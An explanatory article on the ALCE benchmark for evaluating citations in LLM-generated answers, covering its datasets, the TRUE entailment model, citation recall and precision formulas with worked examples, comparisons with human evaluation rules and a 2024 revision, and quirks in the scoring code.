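# Citation recall and precision in the ALCE benchmark

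## What was ALCE built to measure?

ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) is a benchmark for large language models (LLMs) that answer questions and cite sources for what they write. It consists of a fixed set of test questions and rules for scoring the answers. Its main scores measure how well the cited passages support the sentences that cite them. Tianyu Gao, Howard Yen, Jiatong Yu and Danqi Chen of Princeton University introduced ALCE in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which they released in May 2023 and presented that December at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

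Language models can write fluent text that is false, and researchers call the invented parts hallucinations. Citations let readers check a model's claims. Gao and colleagues also hoped that a model would make fewer errors if it stayed close to the passages it cited. By early 2023, Bing Chat and perplexity.ai were citing web pages in their answers, but nobody had a cheap, repeatable way to measure the quality of those citations.

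### Human rating before ALCE

Before ALCE, people checked answers against their sources. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through Bing and quote extracts from the pages it opened. The extracts were largely meant to let human labelers judge an answer without researching the subject themselves. Even so, a labeler needed about ten minutes to compare two answers. The project gathered about 21,500 comparisons, or about 3,600 hours of work, and two labelers agreed 73% of the time.

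*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs its answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google Search. Paid raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. To limit the cost of rating and avoid questions that overlapped with the training data, the team used filtered subsets of two standard datasets. After they dropped questions without a full set of ratings, 115 remained from one dataset and 121 from the other. Samples this small give imprecise results. On the set of 121, raters found 66.9% of the best model's answers both plausible and supported, with a 90% confidence interval of seven points either way.

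The most similar work to ALCE appeared only a month before it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat on 1,450 queries each, with 34 annotators judging the sentences and their citations. They defined citation recall as the share of statements that the cited pages fully support, and citation precision as the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Annotating a response with citations took about four minutes and cost one dollar. That is a small cost for one response, but researchers have to pay for the whole evaluation again each time they adjust a model and want to know whether its citations have improved.

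Gao and colleagues objected that human evaluation is expensive and hard to reproduce. They also objected that WebGPT and GopherCite relied on commercial search engines and closed models, so other groups could not repeat the experiments. ALCE replaces the live web with a fixed collection of texts and the human annotators with a trained model. It measures citation recall and precision, as the audit by Liu and colleagues did, but uses a different rule for precision.

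### The task

A system under test receives a question $q$ and a corpus $D$, a large collection of short text passages. It must return an output $S$ made up of statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Each statement $s_i$ has a list of cited passages $C_i = \{c_{i,1}, c_{i,2}, \dots\}$, all drawn from $D$.

For the question "When did the US break away from England?", a system might write, as $s_1$, that the US declared independence on July 2, 1776, and cite passages 1 and 2. It might add, as $s_2$, that the two sides later signed the Treaty of Paris on September 3, 1783, and cite passage 3. So $C_1$ holds two passages and $C_2$ holds one. A list can also be empty, which leaves the statement with no support. Gao and colleagues allow at most three citations per statement because they found that more did not usually help.

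The system has to find relevant passages in $D$, write the answer and attach the citations. A weak search can therefore lower the score of a model that writes and cites well.

A passage is about 100 words long, whereas Bing Chat cited entire web pages. Gao and colleagues explain that a person can check a short passage quickly, and that more short passages fit into a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. In 2023, the version of ChatGPT they mainly used could safely hold only five passages alongside its instructions, and some open models could hold only three. Short passages probably also make the automatic check more reliable, since programs that compare a text with its source tend to do worse when the source is long.

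A statement is one sentence of the answer, except in QAMPARI, one of ALCE's three datasets, where the answer is a list and each item counts as a statement. One advantage of using sentences is that a program can find their boundaries. Liu and colleagues also used sentences, for simplicity and reproducibility, and noted that linguists have no clear definition of a "claim" that could serve instead. The unit is coarse. In their example, a sentence says that cups can be made of glass or plastic, with one citation after "glass" and another after "plastic". A reader could verify these two claims separately, but the sentence counts as a single statement.

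Some sentences, such as an offer of further help, need no citation. In the audit of search engines, annotators removed these sentences before scoring. ALCE does not remove them, so a system that writes many of them would lose marks. Gao and colleagues justify keeping them by observing that almost every sentence in the answers they collected contained information that needed a citation.

### The questions and the corpora

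Gao and colleagues took their questions from three existing datasets. They wanted factual questions, for which references matter, with fairly long answers that draw on several sources.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Example | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Factual and ambiguous | When did the US break away from England? | Wikipedia, 21 million passages |
| QAMPARI | Factual, with a list as the answer | Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast? | Wikipedia, 21 million passages |
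| ELI5 | How, why and what | How do student loans affect getting a mortgage? | Sphere, 899 million passages |

In *ASQA* (2022), Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues collected long answers to 6,316 questions that each have more than one right short answer. For example, the question of when the US broke away from England can refer to the declaration of 1776 or the treaty of 1783, and a good answer explains this and gives both dates. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023) reports that ASQA questions have 3.4 different short answers on average. The human-written long answers average 65 words.

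QAMPARI questions have 13 answers on average, spread across different passages, so a system that reads only a few passages will miss most of them. The corpus for both ASQA and QAMPARI is a Wikipedia snapshot from December 20, 2018. The snapshot is out of date, but using it means that every research group searches the same text.

ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for explanations in lay terms. The human answers average 131 words. The subjects range so widely that Gao and colleagues used Sphere, a filtered version of the Common Crawl archive of web pages, instead of Wikipedia. They removed all Reddit pages from it, presumably to stop a system from finding the original thread and copying the reply.

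Gao and colleagues report drawing 1,000 random examples from each dataset's development set, the portion that researchers use for testing while they are still building a system. That number cannot be exact for ASQA, because *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (2022) lists only 948 questions in its development set. ALCE still has nearly 3,000 questions in total. None of them was chosen to test mathematics, computer code or reasoning that chains several facts together, which Gao and colleagues list as gaps.

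ALCE was built to test existing models. Its three datasets contain questions and answers but no examples of correct citation to train on. In the main experiments, the models received written instructions and usually two worked examples, with no change to their parameters. Gao and colleagues left training models to cite for future work.

### Entailment and attribution

To replace the annotator, ALCE needs an automatic test of whether a passage supports a sentence. The test rests on entailment, the relation in which one text (the premise) is enough to establish a sentence (the hypothesis). For example:

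> Premise: Phyllis Schlafly has died at her home in Missouri, aged 92.
> Hypothesis: Phyllis Schlafly died in Missouri.

The premise entails the hypothesis because anyone who accepts the premise has enough information to accept the hypothesis. The premise would contradict a hypothesis that gave her age as 87, and it would neither entail nor contradict a hypothesis that she died in her sleep. ALCE treats these last two cases the same because the premise doesn't establish the hypothesis in either.

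The example adapts one from *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), which compared 12 automatic methods for checking a text against its source, using 11 datasets that people had already labelled. Large entailment models were among the strongest methods, although every method struggled with long inputs. ALCE uses an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, usually called the TRUE model after that study. It outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The name is a little misleading because *TRUE* defines consistency strictly against the source text, regardless of the facts, so a sentence that faithfully repeats a false passage should pass.

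The automatic test is based on a standard for human judges called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out at Google in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to $P$, $s$". Suppose $P$ is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is attributable to $P$ even though the paragraph doesn't state his age, because the listener may calculate it from the dates.

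The original form of AIS also takes account of context. "He was 25 years old" is unclear without knowing who "he" is and which moment is in question, so Rashkin and colleagues have judges work out the full meaning from the preceding conversation before applying the test. Gao and colleagues describe their entailment check as being in accordance with AIS, but it only approximates AIS in how it handles context. The TRUE model receives the cited passages, with their titles, and the sentence being checked, but not the question or the rest of the answer. A sentence that opens with "he" or "this" therefore has to make sense from the passages alone.

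AIS is also narrower than what some earlier human raters had to judge. WebGPT's labelers rated how trustworthy the references were, and they could accept common knowledge as support. GopherCite's raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality and the truth of the sentence to other measures, and ALCE's citation scores also leave them out. The omission matters less for Wikipedia than for Sphere, whose pages come from the open web.

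Raters' outside knowledge would not have closed the gap entirely. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and found no improvement in truthfulness despite its high rate of supported answers. Most misconceptions have some document that supports them, and a quotation from fiction can also look like evidence.

An answer can have perfect citations and still be useless to the person who asked, so Gao and colleagues score each system on three dimensions. Fluency is whether the text reads as coherent, natural prose. Correctness is whether the answer is accurate and covers every aspect of interest, judged against the dataset's reference answer. Citation quality is whether the cited passages support the answer (citation recall) and whether the answer avoids irrelevant citations (citation precision).

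## How is citation recall computed?

ALCE gives each statement in an answer a recall of 1 or 0 and then takes averages. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the TRUE model finds that the cited passages, joined into one text, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0. Gao and colleagues write $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ for the output of the TRUE model and $\operatorname{concat}(C_i)$ for the joined passages. The recall of statement $s_i$ is then

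$$r(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\operatorname{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The recall of an answer $S$ with $n$ statements is the mean

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)$$

A system's score on a dataset is the mean of $R(S)$ over its answers, multiplied by 100.

### From the answer to the entailment check

Gao and colleagues published their scoring code in a file called eval.py. Two later programs adapt that code and show the order of its steps. They are *run_eli5_eval.py*, from a project hosted by Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and *citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py*, from a toolkit called Citelab. Apart from some differences described below, the procedure for an ASQA or ELI5 answer is:

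1. Cut the answer at the first newline and discard the rest.
2. Split the remaining text into sentences with NLTK, a standard Python library for processing language.
3. Copy each sentence without its citation marks. The copy is the hypothesis.
4. Read the citation numbers from the original sentence.
5. Give the sentence 0 if it has no numbers, or if any number is higher than the number of passages supplied.
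6. Keep the first three numbers and ignore any others.
7. Write each cited passage as the word "Title:", its title, a newline and its text. Join these blocks with newlines to form the premise.
8. Send the premise and the hypothesis to the TRUE model and record its output.

Gao and colleagues cut answers at the first newline because models without instruction training can keep generating irrelevant text after it. This penalizes models that write in paragraphs. If an answer opens with "Here is what I found:" on its own line, ALCE scores only that line. It has no citation, so the answer gets 0 no matter how good the citations below it are.

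A citation mark placed after the full stop would probably be attached to the next sentence, because the program splits the text into sentences before it looks for marks. In Gao and colleagues' examples, the marks come before the full stop. Their position within a sentence makes no difference, because the program collects all the citation numbers in the sentence into one list.

The search pattern in *run_eli5_eval.py* matches an opening square bracket followed by digits. If a system writes [1, 2] instead of [1][2], the pattern matches only the first number, so two systems that cite the same passages can get different scores. A newer pattern in *citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py* matches both numbers, and the old one remains in that file as a comment.

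A sentence scores 0 if any of its citations refers to a passage the system wasn't given. For example, if the system received five passages and a sentence cites passages 1 and 7, the sentence scores 0 even if passage 1 fully supports it.

The program ignores any citations after the first three in a sentence. A sentence with four citations still scores 1 if the first three passages are enough to support it, but it scores 0 if an essential fact appears only in the fourth. A citation number that appears twice in the sentence counts as two of the three.

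Titles help because they name the subject, which a 100-word extract from the middle of a Wikipedia article may refer to only as "she" or "the film". The main recall function in *citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py* doesn't add titles, so its users have to include them in the passage text.

Neither program does anything similar to clarify pronouns in the hypothesis. Both have a setting called "decontext", which according to their comments rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense alone, but their recall functions don't use it.

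### List answers in QAMPARI

A QAMPARI answer is a list, and an item such as "Farewell My Concubine" makes no claim that a passage could entail. The two programs therefore put the question in front of each item. The hypothesis becomes:

> Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast? Farewell My Concubine

QAMPARI is thus the only ALCE dataset for which the TRUE model's input includes the question. The hypothesis is still not an ordinary sentence, and the model may be less accurate on it than on a plain statement. Gao and colleagues compared their citation scores with human judgements only on ASQA and ELI5, so their human evaluation does not show whether this is the case.

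Each item needs its own citation. If one passage supports three films, the system has to cite it three times. The programs find the items by splitting the answer at commas, so they also split names that contain a comma. They would treat the film *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* as two items, and "The Good" would score 0 because it would have no citation.

### The TRUE model

The TRUE model is a version of T5-XXL, a language model from Google. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, lists six training sets:

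| Training set | Contents |
|---|---|
| SNLI | Pairs of short sentences, with photo captions as premises |
| MNLI | Sentence pairs from many kinds of speech and writing |
| FEVER | Claims with evidence from Wikipedia |
| SciTail | Statements based on science exam questions, with sentences from the web as premises |
| PAWS | Sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning |
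| VitaminC | Claims with nearly identical pieces of evidence, only some of which support the claim |

FEVER and VitaminC are close to what ALCE needs, since they involve checking a claim against a piece of text. PAWS and VitaminC are also useful because the TRUE model must not treat similar wording as support. A sentence that a system writes from a passage will share many words with it even if the system gets a date or a name wrong.

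These training sets only partly match ALCE's task, because they mostly use premises of one or a few sentences, whereas ALCE's premise can contain three passages of about 100 words each. ELI5 is probably the hardest of ALCE's datasets for the model, because its answers are explanations and its passages come from the open web.

The model also differs from the entailment model that Honovich and colleagues tested in *TRUE*. They trained theirs on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, while the released model was trained on the six datasets above. The accuracy figures in *TRUE* therefore don't apply exactly to the model that ALCE uses.

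The input is a single line of text with two labels:

> premise: (the joined passages) hypothesis: (the sentence)

T5-XXL gives its verdict as text, and the programs count any output except "1" as 0. They don't record how confident the model was, so a borderline case affects the score as much as a clear one. Recall needs one query to the model for each sentence with valid citations. Gao and colleagues found that the verdicts matched human judgements of recall 85.1% of the time.

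### A worked example

Suppose a system answers the question "When did the US break away from England?" in four sentences. Passage 1 reports that Congress voted for independence on July 2, 1776. Passage 3 reports that American and British negotiators signed the Treaty of Paris on September 3, 1783. The passage names Benjamin Franklin and John Adams as American signers but does not mention John Jay.

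| Sentence | Cited passages | Entailed? | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress voted for independence on July 2, 1776. | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Congress voted for independence in 1776, and American and British negotiators signed the Treaty of Paris in 1783. | 1 and 3 | Yes, by the two together | 1 |
| Benjamin Franklin, John Adams and John Jay signed the Treaty of Paris for the US on September 3, 1783. | 3 | No, because the passage omits Jay | 0 |
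| I hope this answers your question. | None | No query | 0 |

If the TRUE model judges each case correctly, the recall of the answer is

$$R(S) = \frac{1 + 1 + 0 + 0}{4} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

The evaluator in *citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py* would give the same answer a different score, 2/3, because by default it keeps only the first three sentences and so would drop the closing courtesy.

### Joint support

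Neither passage 1 nor passage 3 alone supports the whole sentence about the vote and the treaty. ALCE still gives the sentence a citation recall of 1 because it tests the passages together. This suits questions whose answers combine several sources. Earlier work by Bohnet and colleagues applied the AIS standard to short answers that each relied on a single document.

Because the cited passages are tested together, a system could also attach three passages to every sentence with little risk of lowering its citation recall. In logic, adding text to a premise can never stop it from entailing a hypothesis. A trained model doesn't follow logic perfectly, so a longer premise may sometimes change its output from 1 to 0. ALCE uses citation precision to penalise unnecessary citations.

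### Partly supported sentences

The sentence about the signers is true, and passage 3 supports everything in it except one name, but it still scores 0, the same as a sentence that is entirely made up. Liu and colleagues also required full support in their audit of search engines, so ALCE is no stricter than the human evaluation that came just before it.

The rule makes recall depend on how a writer divides facts into sentences. If the system had written one sentence about Franklin and Adams and another about Jay, both citing passage 3, it would have scored 1 and 0 instead of a single 0. The effect grows with the number of facts. Suppose the cited passages support each fact with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. A sentence that contains five facts then has full support with probability

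$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

A system that puts five facts in every sentence would have an expected recall of about 59. The same system would have an expected recall of 90 if it put one fact in each sentence, even though its evidence would be no better. Some later metrics score units smaller than a sentence.

### Sentences without citations

The polite sentence at the end of the example lowers the recall from 2/3 to 2/4. Gao and colleagues accepted this because they found such sentences rare. Their instructions asked for a concise answer, which probably discouraged them. Cutting the output at the first newline also removes any closing remark that a model puts in a separate paragraph.

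An answer to an ASQA question may include a sentence explaining the question's ambiguity. This helps the reader, but like a courtesy, the sentence scores 0 for citation recall if the system leaves it uncited. It may score 0 even with a citation, because a passage about the Treaty of Paris, for example, is unlikely to discuss what the question means.

### Averages and empty answers

ALCE averages citation recall over the sentences in each answer, then over all answers, so every answer has equal weight and a sentence in a short answer affects the final score more than one in a long answer. Suppose one answer has a single sentence, which is supported, and another has nine sentences, three of them supported. The answers score 1 and 1/3, and their mean is about 0.67. Pooling all ten sentences would instead give 4/10, or 0.4.

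An empty answer has no sentences to average, so the formula would divide by zero. The published definition doesn't cover this case, and the two adapted programs handle it differently. *run_eli5_eval.py* leaves empty answers out of the average, while *citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py* counts them as 0. If a system returned empty answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and averaged 60 on the rest, its recall would be 60 under the first program and 54 under the second.

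This difference affects only ASQA and ELI5. Both programs split QAMPARI answers at commas, so an empty answer becomes one blank item, which scores 0 because it has no citation.

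## How is citation precision computed?

ALCE gives each citation a precision of 1 or 0. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a citation recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant to that statement. An answer's precision is the share of its citations that score 1.

Precision penalizes unnecessary citations, which rarely lower recall. Gao and colleagues prioritize recall, but they also want precision because each extra citation gives readers another passage to check.

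### The test for an irrelevant citation

A citation $c_{i,j}$ is irrelevant to its statement $s_i$ if both of these conditions hold:

- (a) The cited passage does not entail the statement alone: $\phi(c_{i,j}, s_i) = 0$.
- (b) The statement's other citations still entail it together: $\phi(\operatorname{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}), s_i) = 1$.

As before, $\phi$ is the output of the TRUE model. The expression $C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}$ means the statement's list of citations with $c_{i,j}$ taken out. The precision of a single citation is then

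$$p(c_{i,j}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(s_i) = 1 \text{ and } c_{i,j} \text{ is not irrelevant} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the precision of the whole answer is

$$P(S) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(c_{i,j})}{\sum_{i} |C_i|}$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of citations that statement $s_i$ has. A system's score on a dataset is the mean of $P(S)$ over its answers, multiplied by 100. Within an answer, a sentence with three citations has three times the weight of a sentence with one, whereas recall gives every sentence the same weight.

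The four-sentence answer about American independence contains four citations. The single citation for the vote scores 1, and so do both citations for the vote and the treaty, since that sentence needs both. The citation for the three signers scores 0 because its sentence has a recall of 0. The closing courtesy has no citations and doesn't enter the calculation. The precision is

$$P(S) = \frac{1 + 2 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.75$$

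When a sentence has only one citation, the programs *run_eli5_eval.py* and *citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py*, which adapt ALCE's scoring code, use the sentence's recall score as the citation's precision score, because a passage that entails the sentence on its own can't be irrelevant to it. Recall and precision are therefore equal for any answer in which every sentence has exactly one valid citation.

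For a supported sentence with two or three citations, ALCE tests whether each cited passage supports the sentence alone. If a passage fails, ALCE tests whether the others support the sentence without it. With three citations, this can take six queries to the TRUE model in addition to the one for recall. Precision therefore depends on more of the model's outputs than recall does, and an error in any of them can change the result.

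### Why the statement must be supported first

Condition (b) only makes sense for a statement that has full support. Suppose a sentence about the Treaty of Paris cites two passages about student loans. Neither passage entails the sentence, so condition (a) holds for both. Removing either one leaves a passage that doesn't entail the sentence, so condition (b) fails for both. By these two conditions alone, neither citation counts as irrelevant, and the sentence would get 2/2 even though both are useless. Gao and colleagues prevent this by requiring a statement to have a recall of 1 before any of its citations can score.

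In *citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py*, the main scoring function includes the requirement, but a separate function, cite_pr, leaves it out for sentences with more than one citation. That function would give the two student loan passages full precision. It would give a single student loan passage 0, so a system could raise its precision by adding a second useless citation.

Under this requirement, the citation for the three signers scores 0 because the sentence as a whole isn't fully supported, even though a reader would still find the cited passage useful. One missing fact therefore lowers both recall and precision. If the sentence had three citations, all three would score 0, and precision would fall further.

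### Why ALCE does not ask for the fewest possible sources

Under condition (a), a passage that entails the statement on its own is never counted as irrelevant, even if other cited passages also entail it. Gao and colleagues chose this over requiring a minimal set, in which removing any citation would leave the statement unsupported. They observe that human writers often cite several similar sources to make a claim more credible, and that readers may welcome this for critical claims such as medical advice.

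A rule requiring a minimal set of citations would also be awkward to apply to individual citations. If two passages each fully support a sentence, one of them is redundant, but nothing in the passages determines which citation should be counted as imprecise.

### Four combinations of passages

The protection covers only passages that prove a whole sentence. The effect is easiest to see with a sentence that asserts two facts, A and B:

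> Congress voted for independence in 1776 (A), and American and British negotiators signed the Treaty of Paris in 1783 (B).

Suppose the corpus has three kinds of relevant passages. A vote passage proves only A, a treaty passage proves only B, and an overview proves both. If the TRUE model makes no mistakes, the scores are as follows.

| Passages cited | Result of the test | Precision |
|---|---|---|
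| Two overviews | Each overview entails the sentence alone. | 2/2 |
| One vote passage and one treaty passage | Neither entails the sentence alone, but the sentence loses its support if either goes. | 2/2 |
| One vote passage and one overview | The overview entails the sentence alone. The vote passage doesn't, and the overview is enough without it. | 1/2 |
| One vote passage and two treaty passages | The sentence needs the vote passage. It can lose either treaty passage as long as the other stays. | 1/3 |

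Recall is 1 in every row. Gao and colleagues don't discuss the combination in the last row, so its score is derived from their rule. The program tests every citation against the full original list, so when it tests either treaty passage, the other is still there to prove B. Both passages therefore look dispensable and score 0, although the sentence would lose its support if both were removed.

This score is lower than a minimal-set rule would give, since that rule would treat one of the three citations as surplus and might score the list 2/3. ALCE gives a higher score than a minimal-set rule when each passage alone proves the whole statement, and a lower score when the passages prove the same part of it.

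A fully supported sentence can have a citation precision of 0. Suppose a sentence names Franklin, Adams and Jay as signers and cites three passages, each of which names a different two of them. No passage supports the sentence alone, but any two together do. Each citation therefore meets both conditions for being irrelevant, and the sentence has a precision of 0/3 with a recall of 1.

Precision also depends on how the facts are divided into sentences. If the system had put the vote and the treaty into separate sentences, the vote passage would score 1/1 and the two treaty passages 2/2. The same facts with the same three citations would then have a precision of 3/3 instead of 1/3.

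### The problem of partial support

When a vote passage is cited with an overview, the vote passage supports half of the sentence, and a reader could use it to confirm the date of the vote. ALCE still gives it the same score as a passage about student loans cited in its place, because neither the vote passage nor the student loan passage entails the sentence alone, and the overview entails it without them.

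Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They give the example of a statement with three citations, where two passages together entail the statement and the third establishes part of what they establish. The rule counts the third passage as irrelevant, but they write that it should not be penalized. When they compared the automatic test with human labels, they found that it flags too many citations as irrelevant for this reason.

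This happens because the TRUE model gives 0 both to a passage that supports nine tenths of a sentence and to a passage on another subject. Condition (b) makes up for this in some cases. It shows that a vote passage and a treaty passage are both necessary when they appear together, but it can't detect partial support that another passage duplicates.

### The human rule of Liu and colleagues

The audit of search engines by Liu and colleagues used a finer scale. Annotators judged whether each citation gave its statement one of three levels of support:

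- Full support means that the page supports all of the information in the statement.
- Partial support means that the page supports some of the information, while the rest is missing from the page or contradicted by it.
- No support means that the page supports no part of the statement.

For a statement with several citations, the annotators also judged whether the pages fully supported it when taken together. The precision of a response is

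$$\frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations in the response, and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ counts citations that partially support their statement, but only when the cited pages together fully support it and no single page does so alone.

Liu and colleagues illustrate how they treat partial support with the sentence "cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol." One cited page mentions only cardiovascular health, and the other mentions only cholesterol. Both citations count, because a system should not be penalized for combining information from several sources. ALCE would also score this sentence 2/2.

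The two rules differ when partial support overlaps. If a sentence cites one passage about the vote and two about the treaty, annotators would mark all three citations as partial. The passages support the sentence together but not alone, so the annotators' rule gives 3/3, while ALCE gives 1/3. The three passages that each name two signers would also score 3/3 instead of 0/3.

The human rule doesn't count every partly supporting citation. When a vote passage is cited with an overview, the overview fully supports the statement alone, so the vote passage doesn't count and the score is still 1/2. Gao and colleagues say that the rule solves the problem they describe, which is correct if the two other passages in their example entail the statement only in combination. If one of them were enough alone, the partly supporting passage would not count under the human rule either.

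Gao and colleagues used a more lenient rule in their human evaluation. Their annotators chose among the same three levels, and a citation scored 1 if its statement had a recall of 1 and the citation gave it full or partial support. The vote passage beside the overview counts under that rule, so the pair scores 2/2. Some of the disagreement between ALCE's precision and the human evaluation must therefore come from the difference in definition, and would remain even if the TRUE model made no mistakes.

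Gao and colleagues (2023) didn't automate the three-level rule because they knew of no model that could judge whether a passage partly supports a claim. They tried prompting ChatGPT to do it, with poor results, and left training a better model on labeled examples to future work. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a later proposal to replace the entailment model with an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether a source supports a claim.

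### A revised precision from 2024

In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) kept the TRUE model and changed the definition of a relevant citation, which repairs part of the problem without a three-level model. They objected that two passages with the same information can make each other look irrelevant when a statement cites both. This happens only if neither passage entails the statement alone and another citation supplies the rest, as with the two treaty passages.

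Under the revised definition, a citation is relevant if it meets either of two conditions:

- The passage entails the statement alone.
- The passage entails the statement in combination with some of the statement's other citations, and those others don't entail it without the passage.

ALCE tests whether a citation is necessary to the full list, while the revision tests whether it is necessary to at least one selection from the list. A treaty passage passes the revised test because the vote passage doesn't entail the sentence alone but does when combined with that treaty passage. This comparison can leave out the other treaty passage.

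The rules give these scores for the combinations above, with one more row for a passage that has no bearing on the sentence:

| Passages cited | ALCE | Liu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues' annotators | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two overviews | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Vote and treaty | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Vote and overview | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Vote, treaty and treaty | 1/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
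| Overview and student loans | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The revision agrees with the human rule of Liu and colleagues in every row. It also takes little compute under ALCE's limit of three citations. Three passages can form only seven selections (three single passages, three pairs and the full set), and ALCE's own test may already have to check all seven. Without the limit, ten citations could form 1,023 selections.

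The formula that Qian and colleagues print omits a requirement in their verbal definition that the other citations alone must not entail the statement. The formula as printed would make the student loans passage relevant, because that passage and the overview together entail the sentence. Almost any useless citation would also count as relevant if it appeared with a good one. The scores in the table follow the verbal definition.

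Qian and colleagues do not claim that their version is better for every purpose. They describe ALCE's precision as favoring concise citation and theirs as allowing comprehensive citation, and they report both. They tested seven models that received two worked examples in the prompt, and six of the same models after further training, which makes 13 systems. The questions came from ASQA, ELI5 and WebGLM-QA, a dataset whose answers and citations GPT-3 generated. Since they scored the same outputs by both definitions, subtracting one score from the other gives the change in points:

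| Dataset | Lowest change | Median change | Highest change | Systems whose score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | +0.9 | +3.6 | +15.7 | 0 of 13 |
| ELI5 | +1.8 | +4.4 | +22.4 | 0 of 13 |
| WebGLM-QA | −7.6 | −3.7 | +4.7 | 10 of 13 |

Changing the definition of precision typically shifts scores by a few points on ASQA and ELI5, but GPT-3.5 gains much more. Its precision rises from 24.9 to 47.2 on ELI5, moving it from last to third among the seven prompted models, and from 51.9 to 67.6 on ASQA, moving it from fifth to first.

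The drops in score on WebGLM-QA are hard to explain because the revised definition, as worded, should never lower a score. A citation is relevant under ALCE's rule if it entails the statement alone or if the other citations fail to entail the statement without it, and either condition also satisfies the revised definition. Qian and colleagues do not comment on the drops.

One possible cause is a difference in averaging. Qian and colleagues describe precision as an average over all the citations in a dataset, whereas ALCE's code averages within each answer first. If they calculated one column each way, the change in score would reflect both the new definition of relevance and the new average. The difference in averaging could also explain some of the large rise for GPT-3.5, because an answer without citations counts as 0 in ALCE's average but would have no weight in an average over all citations.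 The reported figures don't isolate the effect of redefining relevance.

### Edge cases in the code

The formula for $P(S)$ divides by the number of citations, so it is undefined for an answer with none. Both *run_eli5_eval.py* and *citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py* give such an answer a precision of 0. An uncited sentence has no effect on precision if another sentence in the answer has a citation. Adding one correct citation to a ten-sentence answer with none would raise precision from 0 to 1, but recall only from 0 to 0.1.

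The treatment of passage numbers that don't exist is more surprising. Suppose a system receives five passages and writes two sentences. One sentence cites passage 1, which supports it. The effect of the other sentence depends on what it cites:

| Citation in the other sentence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 4, which doesn't support the sentence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Passage 7, which doesn't exist | 1/2 | 1/1 |
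| None | 1/2 | 1/1 |

When the programs find a number above the range, they set the sentence's recall to 0 and skip the line that adds its citations to the denominator. An invented passage number therefore lowers a system's scores less than a real passage that fails to support the sentence. The skipped line counts all of the sentence's citations, so if the sentence cited passages 4 and 7 together, the bad citation of passage 4 would also go uncounted. The cite_pr function in *citekit/evaluator/evaluator.py* does count invented citations, and it would give the answer that cites passage 7 a precision of 1/2.

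The check catches only numbers that are too high, so a citation of passage 0 passes. The programs subtract one from each number, and Python treats the resulting index of −1 as the last item in a list. If the system received five passages, the TRUE model would test a statement citing passage 0 against passage 5.

The programs keep only the first three citations in a sentence, so any later ones don't affect the precision score either. For example, a sentence that cites one overview followed by nine useless passages scores 1/3 rather than 1/10.

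Citing a passage more than once can also lower the score. Suppose the sentence about the vote and the treaty cites the vote passage once and the treaty passage twice. The programs don't merge the duplicates. When they test one copy, the other remains and still proves B, so both copies score 0. The sentence gets 1/3, even though it needs both passages.

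## Why are correctness and fluency scored separately?

ALCE's citation scores for ASQA and ELI5 take no account of the question or the reference answer. Suppose someone asks when the US broke away from England, and a system replies:

> Benjamin Franklin and John Adams signed the Treaty of Paris for the US [3].

If passage 3 names both men as signers, recall and precision are both 1, even though the reply gives no date. In QAMPARI, the TRUE model's input also includes the question, so an item that doesn't answer it should fail. But a system that lists one film and cites it properly still gets full marks for its citations, however many films it leaves out.

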